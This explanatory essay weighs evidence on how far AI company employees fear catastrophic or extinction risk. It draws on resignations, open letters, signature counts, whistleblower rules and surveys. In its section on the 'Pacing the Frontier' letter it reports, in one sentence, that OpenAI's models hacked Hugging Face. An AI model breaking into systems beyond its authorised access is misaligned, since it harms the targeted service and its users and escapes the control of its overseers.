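Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training a model) at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. The posts had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He also accused many executives of sounding calmer in the press than in private, which is a claim about what other people believe.

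Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic replied that night. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and estimated the chance at above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that extinction could come within a few years and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

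Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he believed what he wrote. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI in the same posts. An employee who wasn't worried would have had little reason to give up the shares, unless he expected to gain from the attention.

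Hubinger took a smaller risk. He kept his job, and within days Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). An Anthropic employee who warns of extinction is saying something close to what his chief executive says. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence is better evidence of his candour, because it reflected badly on Anthropic's work while the company was preparing to sell shares.

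The exchange shows that three named people held these views and that each presented the fear as common among people who build AI. It doesn't establish what Anthropic's leaders believe. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that Hubinger's number was his own estimate, not a company forecast. Coxon didn't name any executives or give an example of one softening a remark for the press. Marks's post supports him, but both men may have been repeating a view common inside the company. Amodei's reply can't settle the question because he made it in public, after Coxon's posts had become famous.

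Marks's remark about seniority could be true for several reasons. Senior staff may see alarming results earlier. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about AI, and they first hired people who shared that worry. The workforce then grew from about 940 people to 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If many of the newcomers were ordinary engineers and salespeople, the longest-serving staff would be the most worried even if nobody had become more afraid since joining. Researchers would have to question the same people over several years to tell these explanations apart.

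Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to race to have that effect. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would probably have left this out. He said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. Company documents may contain the argument about less careful rivals, but they rarely show how much fear is behind it.

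### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The letter says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

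akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 names and anonymous entries. Nolan put the total at more than 1,300 by September. The companies' responses in the table come from Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and from Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

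| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Senior signatories | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Amodei and four other co-founders | Welcomed the letter; had said in June that the world should have the option of a pause |
| OpenAI | 330 | Its chief scientist and chief research officer | Agreed that development might need pacing |
| Google | 191 | DeepMind's chief strategy officer; a vice president for AI safety | Said it was committed to developing AI safely |
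| Meta | 62 | The chief scientist of its AI laboratory | Declined to comment |

The other 18 worked elsewhere, at companies such as Microsoft and Thinking Machines.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the letter's organisers for writing "pacing" instead of "pause", asking only for preparations, and not spelling out the threat to human survival. These choices made the letter easy to sign, because people didn't have to accept any particular view of the danger. He also says the letter shows unmistakably that many employees are "terrified", but it can't show that, because calmer people could have signed it too.

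The signatories who added comments differed widely in their views. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown. Jon Wolverton of Google didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Only 70 people had commented by 28 July, probably those with the strongest or most unusual opinions.

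A signature also meant different things at different companies. At Anthropic, someone who wasn't worried could sign to support a position that Amodei and the company had already taken. Google and Meta hadn't endorsed the letter, so their employees had less assurance that management would approve. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous. Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have feared trouble at work or with a future employer.

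### What share of staff signed

Anthropic's 533 signatories equal about 10% of its workforce at the end of September. The share in July was probably a little higher, because the company was still growing fast. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so it has no comparable official headcount. If it employed 4,000 to 8,000 people, its 330 signatories were 4% to 8% of the staff. Google and Meta employ so many people outside AI that signatories as a share of all staff would mean little.

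The share of employees who signed can differ widely from the share who are worried, depending on who chose to sign. Suppose that half of Anthropic's worried employees signed and nobody else did. A signing rate of 10% would then mean that 20% of the staff were worried. If instead only 12% of the worried employees signed, because most were busy or disliked petitions, and 5% of the others signed out of loyalty, the same rate would mean that about 71% were worried. Nobody knows which assumptions are closer to the truth.

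At least five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed, a far higher share than among the staff as a whole. This fits Marks's remark about seniority, but a founder's signature is also part of the company's public position, so it is more likely than a junior employee's to be corporate messaging.

### Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

Employees can also reveal that a company has chosen not to publish something. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four unnamed sources said this reluctance had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left that September after concluding it had become difficult to publish high-quality work. In a parting message to colleagues,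 he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He also wrote that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. These are reasons to do more than publish, but they don't explain why a company would publish less. According to WIRED, OpenAI also said that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

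Kwon's side of the dispute is better documented than Cunningham's. WIRED obtained a copy of Kwon's memo but relied on its sources for Cunningham's message, and Cunningham declined to comment. Cunningham's complaint also became harsher as others repeated it. In Briefly's version, he accused the team of acting like OpenAI's "propaganda arm", a stronger charge than advocacy. This is a reason to look for the witness's own words when testimony is third-hand.

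The dispute was about economic harm, so it is not evidence of fear of extinction. It does affect how to interpret a company's silence, because outsiders rarely know whether the company has unfavourable results to withhold. If the four sources are right, OpenAI's economists had unfavourable findings that the company didn't want to release, so the absence of such papers doesn't show that its staff were optimistic.

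### What keeps staff quiet

Until May 2024, outsiders could also easily misread the silence of former OpenAI employees. Vox revealed that month that the company's exit papers asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign when he left in April, even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

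Keeping the ban on criticism secret misled outsiders more than the ban itself did. Had outsiders known about the ban, they could have ignored former employees' silence. Without that knowledge, they could easily have assumed that people who left without complaint had no complaints. Statements about OpenAI by people who left before May 2024 are therefore poor evidence of what those people thought at the time, unless they had refused to sign the agreement.

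In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, asking companies to abandon agreements that bar criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns and let staff speak publicly. The Verge Today reports that they considered existing whistleblower laws insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law.

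Legislators have since added some protection. California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it protects reports to managers and authorities, not to the public. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted publicly on X, so the law probably wouldn't have protected him. In Europe, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. U.S. senators introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

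Employees also need to know what will happen if they complain. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found in 2025 in its *Call on AI Companies* that five of the six companies it examined didn't publish their whistleblowing policies. The group has since documented 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones. Most of the named insiders first raised the problem internally, as Sutskever did with his memo to OpenAI's directors. AIWI reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but this is weak evidence about a typical complaint, because one that a manager ignored and the employee then dropped would never have reached AIWI's list.

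Employees can have a strong financial reason to stay silent even when no contract requires it. Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price at the end of June 2026, by the accounting measure that International Business Times UK reports. That would average about $18.5 million for each of 5,300 employees, although early staff and some former employees hold much more than recent recruits. Only about half of that value was in options that holders could already exercise. Eligible staff could transfer 10% of their covered shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's annual results. An employee who posts an alarming message in the meantime may reduce the value of their own and their colleagues' shares and options.

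### Surveys and interviews

A survey could reach people who never post anything. Researchers would need to question a random sample of staff at each company, protect their identities and ask everyone about the same danger over the same period. No one appears to have published such a survey of the leading AI developers.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes the closest available evidence, a report commissioned by the US government and based on interviews with more than 200 people, including officials and outside experts as well as staff. One of the report's authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The interviewers didn't draw a random sample, and worried employees are more likely to agree to an interview. The report is therefore good evidence that serious private concern existed inside several companies in 2024, but not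 of how common it was.

AIWI has been running an anonymous survey of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. Its questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle concerns. Anyone at the six companies may answer, so people who already have a complaint are more likely to take part. To exclude impostors without identifying respondents, the group asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises not to collect metadata but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form, a contradiction that might deter cautious employees from taking part.

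Surveys of AI researchers in general have much larger samples but mostly reach people outside these companies. In the 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers said what worried them most about AI, only 3% of answers named existential risk, with about the same figure in universities and industry. The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misuse. But a company could quote only the RAI UK result to suggest that researchers are calm, just as a campaign group could use the 2022 survey to suggest alarm.

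### Who speaks and who doesn't

Employees who are very worried have a reason to leave and explain why. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from a leading AI company since 2023. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Nobody keeps a similar count of engineers who think the danger is small and stay in their jobs. They have little to announce, journalists have little reason to quote them, and at Anthropic they would contradict the founders if they spoke publicly. An outsider who hears only from those who leave will therefore overestimate how worried the average employee is.

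Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that departures that year had cut the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI from about 30 to about 16. If the most worried people left first, a later survey would show less concern among staff even though nobody had changed their mind. Some of those who left joined competitors. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, signed the July 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee. Such moves may explain part of the difference between the two companies' signature counts.

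Owning shares in a developer can bias an employee's testimony in either direction. An employee who expects to sell soon has a reason to avoid frightening investors, but one who thinks that talk of danger makes the technology sound powerful has a reason to bring it up. Employees who have sold shares have less to lose by speaking freely. In April 2026, current and former Anthropic staff were among those who could sell shares in a $4.66 billion purchase, so some of them had less to lose than Coxon did when he resigned.

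A witness's choice of job also affects how informative their testimony is. Hubinger leads research on alignment, a field that attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, so his high estimate is unsurprising. Coxon's alarm is more informative because he was helping to make models more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, was milder, writing in a comment on the July letter that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down. A safety researcher who left one of these companies and said its leaders were exaggerating the danger would also deserve close attention, because that view would be unexpected from someone who chose that field.
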